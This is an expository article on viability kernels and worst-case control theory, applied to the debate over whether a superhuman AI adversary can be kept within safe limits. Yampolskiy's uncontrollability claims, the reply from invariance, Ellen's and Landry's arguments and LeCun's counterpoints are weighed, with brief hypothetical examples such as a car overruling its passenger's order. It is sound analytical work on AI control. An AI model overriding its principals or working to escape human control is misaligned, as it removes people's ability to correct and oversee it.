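# Whether an adversarial superhuman agent leaves any nonempty viability kernel

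## Controllability, invariance and the worst-case kernel

A viability kernel is the set of all states from which a controller can keep a system within given limits forever. The term comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 monograph. Closely related ideas appear in control theory (the study of how to steer systems) and game theory. When an adversary works against the controller, the kernel gets smaller and may be empty. Those who think advanced AI is uncontrollable and their critics disagree about whether any of the kernel would remain against a superhuman AI agent.

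The mathematics is older than that dispute and came from quite different problems. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, trace one root to Rufus Isaacs, who worked on dogfights and missile evasion for the US Air Force at the Rand Corporation in the early 1950s. Another root is the work of the logician Alonzo Church, who asked in 1962, while studying digital circuits, how to find control rules that work despite uncertain outside actions. Isaacs dealt with states that change continuously and Church with states that jump between finitely many values, but both wanted to know which starting states let a player avoid a bad outcome whatever the other side does.

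### States, moves and limits

In one example that Tomlin and colleagues work through, a group of closely spaced vehicles, platoon A, follows another group, platoon B, on an automated motorway. The *state* is the list of numbers on which the future depends, here A's speed, the gap to B, and the rate at which the gap is changing. The *controller* is the party that tries to keep the state safe, in this case by working A's throttle and brakes. The *opponent* is the party that chooses the disturbance and tries to force the state out of the safe region. Here the disturbance is B's acceleration, which A does not know in advance. The analysis treats B as hostile, even though nobody expects it to try to cause a collision, because a guarantee that holds against a hostile B also holds however else B behaves.

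The *constraint set* K contains every state that counts as acceptable now, whether or not anyone can keep it acceptable. On the motorway, these are the states with a gap of zero or more. The *control set* U contains every move open to the controller at one moment. For A, these are the accelerations that its engine and brakes permit. The *disturbance set* W contains every move that the analyst assumes the opponent can make at one moment, and any guarantee depends on that assumption.

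If time runs in steps, the whole set-up fits in one line:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k \in U,\quad w_k \in W.$$

The state $x_k$, the controller's move $u_k$ and the opponent's move $w_k$ determine the next state. The controller wins if $x_k$ lies in K for all time steps $k \ge 0$, so the opponent needs to force only one exit from K.

### Controllability and controlled invariance

A system has *controllability* if the controller can steer it from any state to any other. Keeping something safe rarely requires a property this strong. A set is *invariant* if the state, once inside, never leaves. Tomlin and colleagues call a set *controlled invariant* if some controller guarantees that a system starting in the set stays there for all future time.

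A heated room shows that a set of states can be controlled invariant even when the system is not controllable. Suppose it is 5 °C outside, the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside each hour, and the heater can add from 0 to 2 degrees an hour. At 20 °C the room loses 1.5 degrees an hour, so a heater set to 1.5 holds it there. The heater can likewise hold any temperature from 18 to 22 °C, where the loss runs from 1.3 to 1.7 degrees an hour, so this range is controlled invariant. But the system is not controllable, because no sequence of settings can bring the room from this range to 0 °C or 30 °C. With the heater off, the room only drifts towards 5 °C, and at full power it levels off at 25 °C.

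A system can also be controllable and still be unable to stay within a given set of states. A pilot can fly an aeroplane to any point in the sky but, even with no adversary, cannot keep it inside a cube of air ten metres wide, because it has to keep moving to stay up. Since neither property implies the other, a proof that a system is not controllable leaves open whether some starting states allow it to stay safe, and that question needs separate methods.

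### From the viability kernel to the worst-case kernel

Suppose platoon A is travelling at 30 metres a second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 75 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle lies 50 metres ahead, A has not yet crashed and the state is still in K, but the crash is certain. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) build their account of safety around such states, which have not failed but from which failure is unavoidable. They point out that telling a controller only to stay out of the failure set at each step is not enough, because this may become impossible. The controller has to stay inside the smaller set of states from which it can avoid failure indefinitely.

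That smaller set is the *viability kernel*, the states from which the controller can stay in K for ever when nobody opposes it:

$$\mathrm{Viab}(K) = \{x_0 \in K : \exists\,(u_0, u_1, \dots)\ \forall k \quad x_k \in K\}.$$

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". A state is in the kernel if at least one sequence of moves from it succeeds. Massiani and colleagues call the kernel the largest safe set, in which a trajectory can remain indefinitely. A trajectory that leaves the kernel fails within finite time.

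With an opponent, a fixed sequence of moves will usually not do, because the controller has to adapt to what has happened. It needs a rule $\mu$ that assigns a move to every state. The *worst-case kernel* is then

$$\mathrm{WK}(K) = \{x_0 \in K : \exists\,\mu\ \ \forall\,(w_0, w_1, \dots)\ \forall k \quad x_k \in K\}, \qquad u_k = \mu(x_k).$$

A single rule must work at every step against every sequence of moves by the opponent. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines the robust viability kernel for an epidemic in the same way, requiring at least one admissible strategy that keeps the state within its limits in every scenario of the uncertain quantities.

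Suppose both platoons on the motorway are travelling at 30 metres per second. If B holds its speed, A can keep any gap it has. But if B can brake at 9 metres per second squared, it can stop in 50 metres while A needs 75, so A needs an initial gap of at least 25 metres even if it brakes at the same instant. States with a gap of 10 metres at this speed therefore belong to the viability kernel but not to the worst-case kernel.

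The controller can keep the state in K forever from at least one starting point exactly when K contains a nonempty robust control invariant set, which is a set in which the controller can hold the state against every disturbance. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025) recall this result, due to the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas, in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*. The worst-case kernel is therefore empty exactly when K contains no such set.

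### Who moves first

In the definition of the worst-case kernel the controller picks its move from the current state alone. It does not see what the opponent is about to do, and the opponent may choose with full knowledge of what the controller has done. How much hangs on this appears from a guard with two doors. In each round the guard blocks one door and an intruder tries one. If the guard must choose first, the intruder takes the other door and is out at once, so the kernel is empty. If the guard sees which door the intruder is heading for, it holds the building for ever. (Tossing a coin does not rescue a guard who chooses first and whose choice the intruder cannot see: it survives $n$ rounds with probability $1/2^n$, which goes to zero.)

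Tomlin and colleagues put the general point as an inequality. Let $J$ be 1 if the next state is safe and 0 if it is not. Then

$$\max_{u \in U} \min_{w \in W} J \ \le\ \min_{w \in W} \max_{u \in U} J.$$

On the left side, the controller commits first and the opponent responds; on the right, the order is reversed. Whoever responds has more information, so they do at least as well as they would by committing first. In the door example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. Tomlin and colleagues always give the advantage to the opponent, to be cautious.

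The *discriminating kernel* is the worst-case kernel when the controller may react to the opponent's current move. Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target*, define it in discrete time through a rule $\sigma(x, w)$ that looks at both the state and the opponent's move. For a set D to hold the state, the worst-case order requires at each point of D

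$$\exists u\ \forall w \quad f(x,u,w) \in D,$$

while the discriminating order requires only

$$\forall w\ \exists u \quad f(x,u,w) \in D.$$

A controller that can observe $w$ can also ignore it, so the discriminating kernel contains the worst-case kernel. If doing nothing is among the opponent's options, both kernels lie inside the viability kernel.

The order of the quantifiers can change whether a set is empty, and papers don't always use the same order for sets with the same name, so the quantifiers are a safer guide than the name. Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets (2019), in *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling*, define their "discriminating" set with ∃u before ∀v, where v is the disturbance, which is the opposite of Cardaliaguet's order. Trodden and colleagues assume that the controller does not know the current disturbance, and their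 step-by-step computation is consistent with this. But their formula for the states that survive $k$ steps begins "for all disturbance sequences there exists a control sequence", which, taken literally, lets the controller know every future disturbance in advance.

### Cardaliaguet's theorems

In continuous time the players push on the velocity of the state: $\dot{x} = f(x,u,w)$. Cardaliaguet (1994), in *A Differential Game With One Target and Two Players*, gives the players names. Ursula, the opponent, wants the state to reach an open target; Victor, the controller, wants it to stay for ever in the closed set K of everything outside the target. (His letters are the reverse of those used here: his u belongs to the opponent.)

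He calls a closed set D a discriminating domain if at every point $x$ of D, and for every outward normal $\nu$ there (an arrow pointing straight out of the set),

$$\sup_{w \in W}\, \inf_{u \in U}\ \langle f(x,u,w), \nu \rangle \le 0.$$

The angle brackets measure how much of the velocity points along $\nu$. Whatever the opponent does, the controller can therefore respond in a way that prevents outward motion. The condition only needs to be checked on the boundary of D, because a continuous path cannot leave D without crossing the boundary.

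His first theorem is that every closed set K contains a largest closed discriminating domain, the discriminating kernel, which may be empty. In discrete time, one can see why a largest such set exists. If the controller can keep the state in D and can also keep it in E, it can keep it in their union by using, at each point, the rule for a set that contains that point. The empty set also meets the definition, since it has no points at which the condition could fail, so the existence of a kernel does not show that it contains any points.

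Cardaliaguet then determines which player wins from each starting point. He allows *nonanticipative* strategies, in which a player may react to the other's past and present moves but not to future ones. If Victor knows what Ursula is playing, he can keep the state in a discriminating domain forever. If Ursula instead knows what he is playing, he can still keep the state within any given margin of the domain up to any given finite time. Victor wins from the discriminating kernel, and Ursula wins from every other point of K, meaning that she can drive the state some fixed depth into the target before some fixed deadline.

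The result has conditions. Both players choose from compact sets (for sets of numbers: closed and bounded), and Victor's is convex. The function $f$ is continuous, it is affine in Victor's move (a constant plus a linear term), and for nearby states it gives velocities that differ at most in proportion to the distance between them. Finally, Isaacs' condition must hold:

$$\sup_{w}\, \inf_{u}\ \langle f(x,u,w), p \rangle = \inf_{u}\, \sup_{w}\ \langle f(x,u,w), p \rangle \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } p.$$

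At any one instant, then, it makes no difference which player reveals their move first. This is true whenever the two players' effects on the motion add together, as the platoons' accelerations do. The effects don't add in the game with the guard at the doors.

Even when Isaacs' condition holds, the order of moves can matter once time comes in steps. Let a point move on a line with velocity $u + w$, where the controller chooses $u$, the opponent chooses $w$, and each has size at most 1. Let K be the interval from −½ to ½. A controller that reacts instantly can cancel every push and keep the point still. Now suppose both players must hold their moves fixed for a time $\tau$, and the controller chooses first. If $\tau$ is at most ½, the controller can steer towards the middle and stay in K whatever the opponent does, so the kernel is all of K. If $\tau$ is larger than ½, the opponent's two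 extreme moves lead to points more than one unit apart, which cannot both lie in K, so the kernel is empty even though the players are equally strong.

Games on a finite graph need no such conditions. *Games on Graphs* (2024) gives the classical theorem that when one player tries to reach a set of target positions and the other tries to prevent it, every position is winning for one player or the other. An empty kernel in these games therefore means that the opponent has a winning strategy from every state in K, not just that no safe strategy has been found.

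A companion paper, *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, 1994), shows that this division of starting points between the two players depends on which strategies are allowed. The state moves in a vertical strip. Its height rises steadily, and as it rises Ursula's sideways push gets stronger and Victor's gets weaker. Above a certain height, a constant push by Ursula takes the state out of the strip from any position. Every state that stays in the strip eventually reaches that height, so the discriminating kernel is empty. But if Ursula must commit in advance to a strategy that varies continuously with the state, there are starting points from which no such strategy is sure to win. Victor is not sure to win from them either, unless he knows her future play. A class of discontinuous strategies restores the division. An empty kernel therefore doesn't prove that the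 opponent can win unless the opponent may use the strategies the theorem assumes.

### Deleting the states that cannot last

For finitely many states there is a simple way to compute the kernel. Start from K. Delete every state from which the opponent can force an exit in one step. Some of the remaining states may have relied on the deleted ones, so look again, now counting a move into a deleted state as an exit, and repeat until nothing changes. In symbols, $K_0 = K$ and

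$$K_{n+1} = \{x \in K_n : \exists u \in U\ \forall w \in W \quad f(x,u,w) \in K_n\}.$$

Swapping the two quantifiers gives the discriminating kernel instead. The set $K_n$ contains the states from which the controller can stay in $K$ for at least $n$ steps. With finitely many states, the procedure must stop, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. Tomlin and colleagues show that the remaining states form the largest controlled invariant subset of $K$.

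The surviving set is a *fixed point*, meaning that another round of deletion leaves it unchanged. The empty set is also a fixed point, and there may be several in between. The procedure starts from all of K and removes only the states that have to go, so it arrives at the greatest fixed point. *GenSys* (2021) describes a software tool for constructing controllers. The tool computes the controller's winning region in this way, as a greatest fixed point, with the controller moving first.

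Cardaliaguet and colleagues use a countdown to prove that the controller loses from every deleted state. Suppose a state was deleted in round 5. The opponent can then force the next state out of the set that was left after round 4, so the next state either lies outside K or was deleted in round 4 or earlier. The opponent repeats this from each new state, and because the round number falls with every step, the state is outside K within five steps. In general, the opponent can force a state deleted in round n out of K within n steps.

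In infinite state spaces, the deletions may go on without end. The procedure in *GenSys* may not terminate for certain systems, but its answer is exact when it does. Cardaliaguet and colleagues show that the infinite sequence of sets still converges to the discriminating kernel if K is closed and the moves satisfy continuity and compactness conditions. If K is also bounded and the kernel is empty, some $K_n$ must already be empty at a finite $n$, because nested, nonempty, closed and bounded sets have a point in common. The opponent can then force an exit from every state in K within the same number of steps. Trodden and colleagues use the converse, that once one $K_n$ is empty, all later ones are too, and K contains no robust control invariant set.

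### A larger disturbance set never helps

Adding moves to the opponent's set W can only shrink the kernel or leave it unchanged. A rule that keeps the state in K against every sequence of moves from the larger set also does so against every sequence from the smaller set, because the larger set allows all of those sequences too. Similarly, giving the controller more moves or enlarging K can only enlarge the kernel or leave it unchanged.

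The kernel can vanish abruptly as the opponent gets stronger. Suppose an opponent in the heated room can open a window, which cools the room by up to $m$ degrees an hour. If the room starts at 18 °C with the heater at full power and the window fully open, it is at $18.7 - m$ °C an hour later. As long as $m$ is at most 0.7, the whole range from 18 to 22 °C stays in the kernel. For any larger $m$, the open window draws the room towards $25 - 10m$ °C even at full power. That is below 18 °C, so no starting temperature in the range is safe. The value at which the kernel goes from the whole range to empty, here $m = 0.7$, is called the *critical disturbance size*.

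On the motorway the kernel never disappears. If B can brake at 12 metres per second squared instead of 9, the gap A needs at 30 metres a second grows from 25 to 37.5 metres. Tomlin and colleagues do not allow vehicles to move in reverse, so the worst B can do is stop instantly, and even then 75 metres would be enough.

### A game with four states

In a game small enough to solve by hand, the worst-case kernel can be empty or nonempty, depending on the opponent's strength. The set K consists of the states 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are distances from failure at 0. At each step the controller adds up to 1 and the opponent subtracts up to $m$. A result above 4 counts as 4, and a result of 0 or less is a permanent failure. The controller can never do better than adding 1, so the order of moves makes no difference. Without an opponent, all four states are safe, so the viability kernel is all of K.

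For $m = 1$ the controller can offset every loss. From state 1, which is one step from failure, the controller adds 1, the opponent subtracts 1, and the state returns to 1. The procedure therefore deletes none of the four states.

For $m = 2$ the opponent can force a net loss of 1 at each step. State 1 is removed first because it falls to 0. State 2 is removed next because it falls to 1, which has already been removed, and states 3 and 4 follow in turn for the same reason.

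| States left after | $m = 1$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 2$, but only 1 at state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| round 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| round 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| round 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| round 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 4 |

A longer ladder would only delay the outcome. With a hundred states instead of four and $m = 2$, the kernel is empty after a hundred rounds. With no cap, a case that a bounded K excludes, each round deletes the lowest remaining number, so the procedure never reaches an empty set even though every number is eventually deleted.

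If $m$ stays at 2 but the opponent can subtract only 1 at state 4, the controller can stay there by adding back what the opponent subtracts. The first three rounds delete the same states as before and the fourth deletes nothing, so the kernel is {4}. Limiting the opponent at one state is enough to make the kernel nonempty, even though the opponent is stronger than the controller at every other state.

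This kernel has no margin. A controller that starts at 3 cannot climb to 4 against an opponent who subtracts 2, and one that slips from 4 to 3 by its own mistake has lost. The kernel depends heavily on where the opponent's limit lies. If the limit is at state 2 instead of state 4, the opponent can push the state from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2, but is too weak at 2 to push it further. Every path to failure passes through 2, so the kernel is then {2, 3, 4}.

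## The uncontrollability arguments and the reply from invariance

The published dispute began with the claim that humans cannot fully control advanced AI, which is broader than the claim that the kernel is empty. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued for it in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution there would cover the easier cases too. He writes that a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, is fully controllable and safe, and that anyone can check its source code.

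### Four kinds of control

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), the journal version of the same paper, distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the side of the road |
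| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it judges that the passenger would benefit from exercise |

He claims that none of the four can give humans both safety and control with complete certainty.

His argument against explicit control is a paradox. If someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!", it can obey only by disobeying, so it fails to follow the order whatever it does. No agent, then, can carry out every possible order. But that doesn't imply any danger, since a parked car given the same order can stay parked.

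Yampolskiy has conceded part of this in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems that limit what AI or its makers can do. He and Brcic note that the proof works for any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even for a person's attempt at self-control. They describe its conditions as "degenerate" and call for more research on the other three kinds of control. Airline pilots could not obey the order "Disobey!" either, yet airlines fly safely. Yampolskiy also mentions a more practical problem with literal obedience, which is that orders can be ambiguous, contradictory or malicious. For example, a car told to stop could obey by stopping dead on a motorway.

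Yampolskiy argues that delegated control fails because the AI then makes the decisions. He is criticizing a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that an AI should carry out what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yampolskiy objects that these are the wishes of some much later humanity. People today might reject them, and the later humanity might value something fatal, such as having no more children. He concludes that we are neither in control nor safe if the AI's values differ from ours, and that the AI is not much use as an adviser if they are the same.

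People would lose control in such a case, but they would not necessarily lose their safety. The car that drives to the gym has overruled its passenger without harming him, and an AI could disagree with people about a great deal while agreeing that they should live. Yampolskiy's examples show that delegated control could end badly, but they don't prove that it must.

He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the two extremes, each of which trades some safety for some control and guarantees neither. But the failure of both extremes is little evidence that the options between them also fail. The heated room gets too cold if the heater stays off and too hot if it stays at full power, but a setting in between keeps the room in range.

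Yampolskiy also considers a fifth kind of control, a merger of human and AI. He expects the human part to become a bottleneck and eventually to drop out.

### Control as a set of states

Brcic and Yampolskiy define system A as controlling system B if A can influence B to achieve A's desired subset of the state space, and they call A safe if it stays within that subset. They add that safety researchers look for worst-case guarantees, which they model as games against an ideal adversary. If K is the desired subset, this is very close to the worst-case kernel.

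Control in this sense does not guarantee safety. One reason, given by Brcic and Yampolskiy, is that people in control often make unsafe choices. Another is that reaching a set is easier than staying in it. The pilot in the earlier example can fly into the ten-metre cube but cannot stay there.

They call an outcome catastrophic if A can never return from it to the desired subset. This matters for choosing K, because under the kernel's definition a single exit from K is a defeat, even if the controller could return a moment later. If K contained only comfortable states, an empty kernel might mean only that some discomfort is unavoidable. For an empty kernel to mean disaster, K has to include every state from which people could still recover.

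### The reply from invariance

Yampolskiy uses control theory as further evidence. He defines controllability as the ability to move a system around its entire configuration space, points out that some systems lack it, and holds that control theory applies directly to superintelligence. The reply from invariance attacks the inference from there to a lack of safety:

1. Controllability requires that the controller can steer the system from any state to any other.
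2. Safety requires only that the state never leaves K.
3. The state never leaves K if it starts in a set inside K where the controller can hold it against every disturbance.
4. Such a set can exist in a system that is not controllable.
5. Therefore a proof that a system is not controllable does not prove that it is unsafe.

The reply follows from standard control theory and has no particular author. The heated room establishes the fourth step because it is not controllable, yet the heater can keep its temperature within some range despite a small enough draught from the window.

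Yampolskiy insists that there is no such thing as partial safety where extinction is at stake. The reply from invariance also requires complete safety, but not complete control. Some readers miss this distinction. For example, *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, by von Wendt and Ellen, summarises his paper as showing that humans cannot control self-improving AGI (artificial general intelligence), whereas his abstract says "cannot be fully controlled".

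The reply succeeds against the appeal to controllability and against the "Disobey!" paradox, since following every order is another form of full steering. It removes a reason to think AI unsafe but does not provide a safe set. Some of Yampolskiy's other evidence needs a separate answer because it doesn't equate safety with steering.

One such result is Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, according to which the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model it. But as Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, the theorem covers only optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. Staying in K requires only a good enough regulator.

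Ashby's law of requisite variety is a bigger threat to invariance. Suppose the opponent has 12 possible moves, the controller has 3 responses and, for any one response, different moves lead to different outcomes. Even a controller that sees each move first must use some response against at least 4 of the moves, so at least 4 different outcomes can occur. If only 3 outcomes are acceptable, the opponent can force a bad one. A superhuman agent with vastly more moves than people have responses could therefore force the state out of K unless K were also very large. But the law depends on different moves having different outcomes, and often they don't, so the number of moves matters less than the number of different effects they have. For example, a thousand wrong keys all leave a locked door shut.

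Brcic and Yampolskiy also list a result about prediction. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will behave in some given harmful way, so nobody can rely on recognising a superintelligence's harmful intent in advance. A controller could still verify some programs, such as the noughts-and-crosses program, and refuse to run the rest. The theorem does not settle whether any superintelligent program would pass.

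### A perpetual safety machine

In 2024, Roman Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*) that controlling superintelligence is like creating a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. He allowed that people can "definitely keep up for a while", but not indefinitely, because the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too big and an attacker has to find only one weakness. In terms of the deletion procedure, he grants that $K_n$, the set of states from which the controller can last $n$ steps, is nonempty for small $n$, but denies that any states remain in the end. The reply from invariance is that safety needs only a set in which the controller can hold the state. This does not answer Yampolskiy's argument, because he denies that such a set exists.

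Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down arguments from the same podcast into premises. Their reconstruction of Yampolskiy's case includes these:

- Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever made to run with no bugs for a hundred years or more.
- Nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely.
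- AI systems keep learning, will eventually modify themselves, and interact with malevolent people.
- Formal verification never reaches complete certainty, and a self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself.
- With existential risks there is no second chance.

They mark the second premise as one that he left unstated, and they do not judge whether any of the premises is true.

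The comparison with perpetual motion gives little support to the claim of uncontrollability. A perpetual motion machine has to do work without drawing energy from outside, so it runs down. A controller can draw energy from outside, and the heater can hold the room at 20 °C for as long as someone supplies it with power. For the comparison to prove anything, safety would have to depend on some quantity that runs down and that nobody can replenish. Yampolskiy points instead to a widening gap in intelligence, but that is a forecast, far less well established than the conservation of energy.

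The premise about bugs is more serious, although safety doesn't require a system with no bugs, since many bugs would never take the state out of K. If the chance of a fatal failure stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of survival is about 37 per cent over one century and less than 1 per cent over five, and it keeps falling towards zero. But if the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total risk over all time is at most 2 per cent. Long-run survival therefore depends on how fast the risk falls. Low odds are also less reassuring against an opponent who searches for bugs. If the opponent can exploit a fatal bug from every state in K, the worst-case kernel is empty, however rarely the bug would occur by accident.

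### Ellen's and Landry's versions

Remmelt Ellen, who posts under his first name, makes a similar argument in a series of forum posts that draw on the work of Forrest Landry, a systems theorist. In *The Control Problem*, Remmelt (2023) claims that no method of control can safely contain the global effects of self-sustaining learning machinery. In *Designing for Perpetual Control*, he imagines a machine that keeps modifying itself in response to the world. If only a tiny fraction of the paths open to it are safe, he asks, won't it eventually end up on an unsafe one?

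A controller may be able to survive forever even if the fraction of safe paths goes to zero. Suppose the controller must press one of two buttons at every step, and one of them is always fatal. After $n$ steps only one path in $2^n$ is safe, but a controller who knows which button is safe can press it every time. The fraction of safe paths matters only if nobody is choosing among them. Ellen considers this objection and grants that engineers can build in mechanisms to correct harmful changes, but he expects complex evolutionary dynamics to defeat them.

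He describes these dynamics in the comments on *Designing for Perpetual Control*. Machine parts and code that help the machinery survive and multiply become more common over time, and he says the conditions that suit machines are toxic to humans. Even if most machines came to care for people, a fairly small group that did not would be enough to wipe out humanity.

*Limits to Control*, a glossary for this line of research, defines AI safety as keeping the conditions that AI causes within the range humans need to survive. That range is a constraint set K, so this argument does not equate safety with full steering either. It also doesn't require an opponent with a plan. Selection among machine parts could push the state out of K, just as platoon B could cause a crash by braking without intending to cause one.

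One commenter on the post objected that humanity is also a machine that never stops learning, so the same logic applies to it. The commenter came close to the reply from invariance by asking what would keep "invariant properties" from being lost as AI systems rewrite themselves, and suggested a protected class of humans and AIs that can expand but never contract. Powerful AIs would have a reason to uphold it, because none of them could be sure of staying powerful. The commenter conceded that this works only if long-lived individuals, or sentient AIs, hold a large share of the power. Ellen answered that machines would attend to their own needs first, and that humans would die out before their turn came.

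According to Petillo (2024) in *Lenses of Control*, other sceptics argue that people already manage complicated systems with few failures, that those failures need not compound, and that a superintelligence would manage still better. Petillo replies that Landry's argument concerns an entirely different category of error. In the comments on *The Control Problem*, Ellen recalls a physicist who insisted that very good error-correcting code would solve the whole problem. Ellen complains that people with such backgrounds often misjudge what error correction involves in practice.

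The two sides disagree about a quantitative question, whether correction can keep up with harmful change. In the heated room, correction stops keeping up once the disturbance reaches the critical size. For AI, someone would have to derive the corresponding inequality, and Ellen asks other researchers to verify any such derivation. Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* describes a field whose purpose is to verify limits and impossibility theorems of this kind, so his posts are better read as a research programme than as a finished proof.

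### The counter-reply

Someone who thinks the kernel is empty can accept the reply from invariance in full and still argue as follows:

1. A superhuman agent is strategic. If its aims conflict with the controller's, it chooses the moves that are worst for the controller.
2. Its abilities grow, so the disturbance set W grows too.
3. A larger W can only shrink the worst-case kernel or leave it unchanged.
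4. A kernel that shrinks may end up empty.
5. Therefore the worst-case kernel may be empty against a superhuman agent, and the fact that safety needs only an invariant set is no assurance that such a set exists.

The third premise is a theorem, while the first two are claims about AI. Dropping the "may" from the conclusion would require further premises. On the motorway, for instance, no improvement in platoon B's brakes empties the kernel. To prove that the kernel is empty, one must show that W grows past the critical disturbance size and that the control set U does not grow enough to compensate.

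Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects defences to keep up with advances in AI. Koçak and colleagues present his argument alongside Yampolskiy's. In their reconstruction, LeCun holds that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, that advances in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as the systems that try to persuade them. In kernel terms, these assistants enlarge U, provided they keep working for humans.

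Koçak and colleagues find that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun describes a game of cat and mouse, in which a defender can lose a round and recover. A kernel analysis can allow for this if K includes every state from which the defender can recover. The defender may then lose many rounds, as long as it can recover from each one.

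Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further than the counter-reply in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that humans would lose a conflict with a hostile superintelligence, even though nobody can predict exactly how. Clara Collier objected in a review for the magazine *Asterisk* that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in AI capabilities, and that the book doesn't argue enough for such a leap. If capabilities rose gradually, people could learn from weaker systems and improve their defences.

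Yudkowsky and Soares do not put their claim in terms of kernels, and it could be true even if the kernel were nonempty. A state is in the kernel if a winning rule exists from that state, whether or not anyone finds it in time, so humans could start inside the kernel and still lose by making a mistake. If the kernel were empty, a superintelligence that played well enough would defeat them even if they made no mistakes.

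## Linear systems and the disturbance size that empties the kernel

Proving that the worst-case kernel is empty requires showing that the opponent's moves exceed the critical disturbance size. A short calculation can often find, or at least bound, that size if the system is linear, meaning that the next state is a sum of fixed multiples of the current state and the two players' moves.

The question goes back to the early 1970s. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) looked for feedback rules that guarantee the state of an uncertain system lies in a specified region despite disturbances. In *Infinite time reachability of state-space regions by using feedback control*, Bertsekas (1972) asked when such a rule can keep the state there forever.

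According to Trodden and colleagues, De Santis gave necessary and sufficient conditions in 1997 on the largest disturbances that a linear system with uncertain parameters can withstand without leaving its constraint set. They also report that Schulze Darup, Schaich and Cannon computed upper and lower bounds on the critical disturbance size for stable systems in 2017. Both results concern systems without a controller.

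### One number to keep in range

Suppose the state is a single number $x$ and K is the interval from $-L$ to $L$. The next state is

$$x' = ax + u + w, \qquad |u| \le \bar u,\quad |w| \le \bar w,$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar w$ are the largest moves that the controller and the opponent can make. The number $a$ describes what happens when neither player acts. If $a$ is above 1, any distance from 0 grows at every step, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a fingertip. If $a$ is between 0 and 1, the distance shrinks. The heated room has $a = 0.9$, because each hour it loses a tenth of its temperature difference from the outside air.

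Let the controller move without seeing $w$, and suppose the deletion procedure has so far left the interval from $-r$ to $r$. The controller's move takes the state to $ax + u$, and the opponent then shifts it by up to $\bar w$ in either direction. To be safe from both shifts, $ax + u$ has to lie between $-(r - \bar w)$ and $r - \bar w$. If $r$ is smaller than $\bar w$, no such number exists and no state survives the next round. Otherwise the controller can reach that range from every $x$ with $a|x| \le r - \bar w + \bar u$. The half-width of the surviving interval therefore follows the rule

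$$r_{n+1} = \min\left(L,\ \frac{r_n - \bar w + \bar u}{a}\right) \quad \text{if } r_n \ge \bar w,$$

and the next set is empty if $r_n < \bar w$.

Take $a = 2$, $\bar u = 1$ and $L = 1$. Starting from $r_0 = 1$, the rule gives $r_n = 1 - \bar w + \bar w/2^n$, which falls towards $1 - \bar w$. The kernel therefore has half-width $1 - \bar w$, provided $r_n$ never drops below $\bar w$. This holds exactly when $1 - \bar w \ge \bar w$, so the critical disturbance size is 0.5.

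Against an opponent with $\bar w = 0.6$, the half-widths are 1, 0.7 and 0.55. Since 0.55 is less than 0.6, the third round leaves no states. The opponent wins even from 0 by always pushing away from the middle. If the controller does nothing at 0, the opponent pushes the state to 0.6. The state then doubles to 1.2, the controller subtracts 1 and the opponent adds 0.6, which gives 0.8. The next step gives $2(0.8) - 1 + 0.6 = 1.2$, which is outside $K$.

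If the controller sees $w$ before it chooses $u$, the same $u$ no longer has to work for both shifts. The controller only has to bring $ax + w$ back into the interval, which it can do for every $w$ if $a|x| + \bar w \le r + \bar u$. The formula for $r_{n+1}$ is the same as before, but the condition $r_n \ge \bar w$ disappears. The half-width is again $1 - \bar w$, and the kernel now lasts until $\bar w = 1$, twice the previous critical size. At that size only the state 0 is left, and the controller stays there by choosing $u = -w$.

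| Opponent's largest move $\bar w$ | Kernel's half-width, controller moves first | Kernel's half-width, controller sees $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | empty | 0.4 |
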